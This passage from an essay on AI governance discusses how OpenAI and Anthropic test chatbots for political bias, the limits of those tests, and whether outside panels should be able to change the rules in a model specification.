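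The method may also exclude the hardest cases. Some examples had needed up to five rounds of feedback, so the researchers began dropping any that the writers hadn't approved after two. This saved time, but a developer would particularly want examples of questions on which careful writers struggled to agree.

### How developers test for even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, whose wording ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a personal political opinion, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less political bias than its earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT answers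 showed signs of it.

A news critique, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and mostly measures whether ChatGPT behaves like a person with opinions. The five faults do amount to a working definition and describe real problems, but an answer could avoid all of them and still give a wrong figure for voter fraud.

Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might be for an essay in favour of voter identification laws and the other for an essay against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides with equal depth and quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

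Paired requests are a good way to catch a model that writes an enthusiastic essay for one party and a reluctant one for the other. They are less useful when the evidence is much stronger on one side. Suppose one user asks for proof that a law stopped thousands of illegal votes, and another asks for proof that it stopped hardly any. If the research supports only the second claim, an accurate model should treat the requests differently, and the test might count this as bias.

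Each company chose its own definition, questions and automatic grader. Outsiders could check the results by having people from both parties grade a sample of answers and by scoring factual accuracy separately. Anthropic made this easier by publishing its questions and grading instructions.

### Should outsiders be able to change the rules?

The best argument for giving outsiders more power comes partly from OpenAI. The company argues that intelligence alone can't tell a model which trade-offs to make, because people disagree about values, and concludes that humans need a written set of rules they can debate and revise. But developing AI doesn't make someone an authority on values either. If the rules affect how millions of people learn about elections, OpenAI's employees have no special claim to decide what counts as a fair answer.

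Dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot, as a company might point out, and this gives them some influence. But it works poorly against a hidden slant, because someone who sees only one chatbot's answer may never learn what it left out. Users who switch can also still be affected by how other voters get their information.

Outsiders may also find mistakes earlier. Staff can't anticipate every question users will ask, and OpenAI says many of its changes came from public feedback. A public discussion page would let critics build on each other's work. Someone who noticed that the rule on objectivity didn't settle the choice between answers A and B could post the example, and others could test whether a proposed rewrite fixed it.

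One objection to open amendment is that it is slow, as Wikipedia's requests for comment often are. A company that finds its model encouraging self-harm can't wait weeks for a decision, but it could change urgent safety rules immediately and discuss them afterwards. Delay matters less for a default on political questions, especially since the model won't follow a new rule until the company has trained it to do so.

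Organised campaigns are a more serious threat. Advocates already edit Wikipedia partly to influence AI models, and one sentence in a specification could affect far more answers than an edit to one article. A party could recruit thousands of supporters to demand a favourable rule, though bridging would make their numbers less useful. The developer could also let anyone propose a change but leave the decision to a randomly selected panel, which a campaign would find harder to fill with its supporters. The developer would have to pay the panel's members and give them enough time to study the proposal.

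The company's legal responsibility is the strongest reason for it to keep some control over the rules. American law generally protects the Wikimedia Foundation from liability for what volunteers write, but it is much less clear that an AI company is similarly protected for what its own model writes. It would be unreasonable to make a company follow a public vote that exposed it to lawsuits or removed a necessary safeguard.

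But this doesn't justify keeping control of every rule. OpenAI's Spec already separates fixed safety rules from defaults, and objectivity is a default. OpenAI could keep control of the safety rules and let an outside panel decide how the model should answer questions about voter identification laws when users haven't asked for a particular approach. It could also keep a veto for legal reasons, if it published an explanation each time it used the veto.

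The panel would need influence over how its rules are applied as well as how they are worded. Wikipedia's neutrality rule came to mean something different on fringe topics mainly because the people applying it changed. In AI training, the people who write the examples and grading instructions have similar power. A developer could accept the panel's rule in favour of proportionate coverage, then continue to reward answers like A. To prevent this, the panel would have to inspect a sample of the training examples and test results, and have the power to rule on disputed ones.
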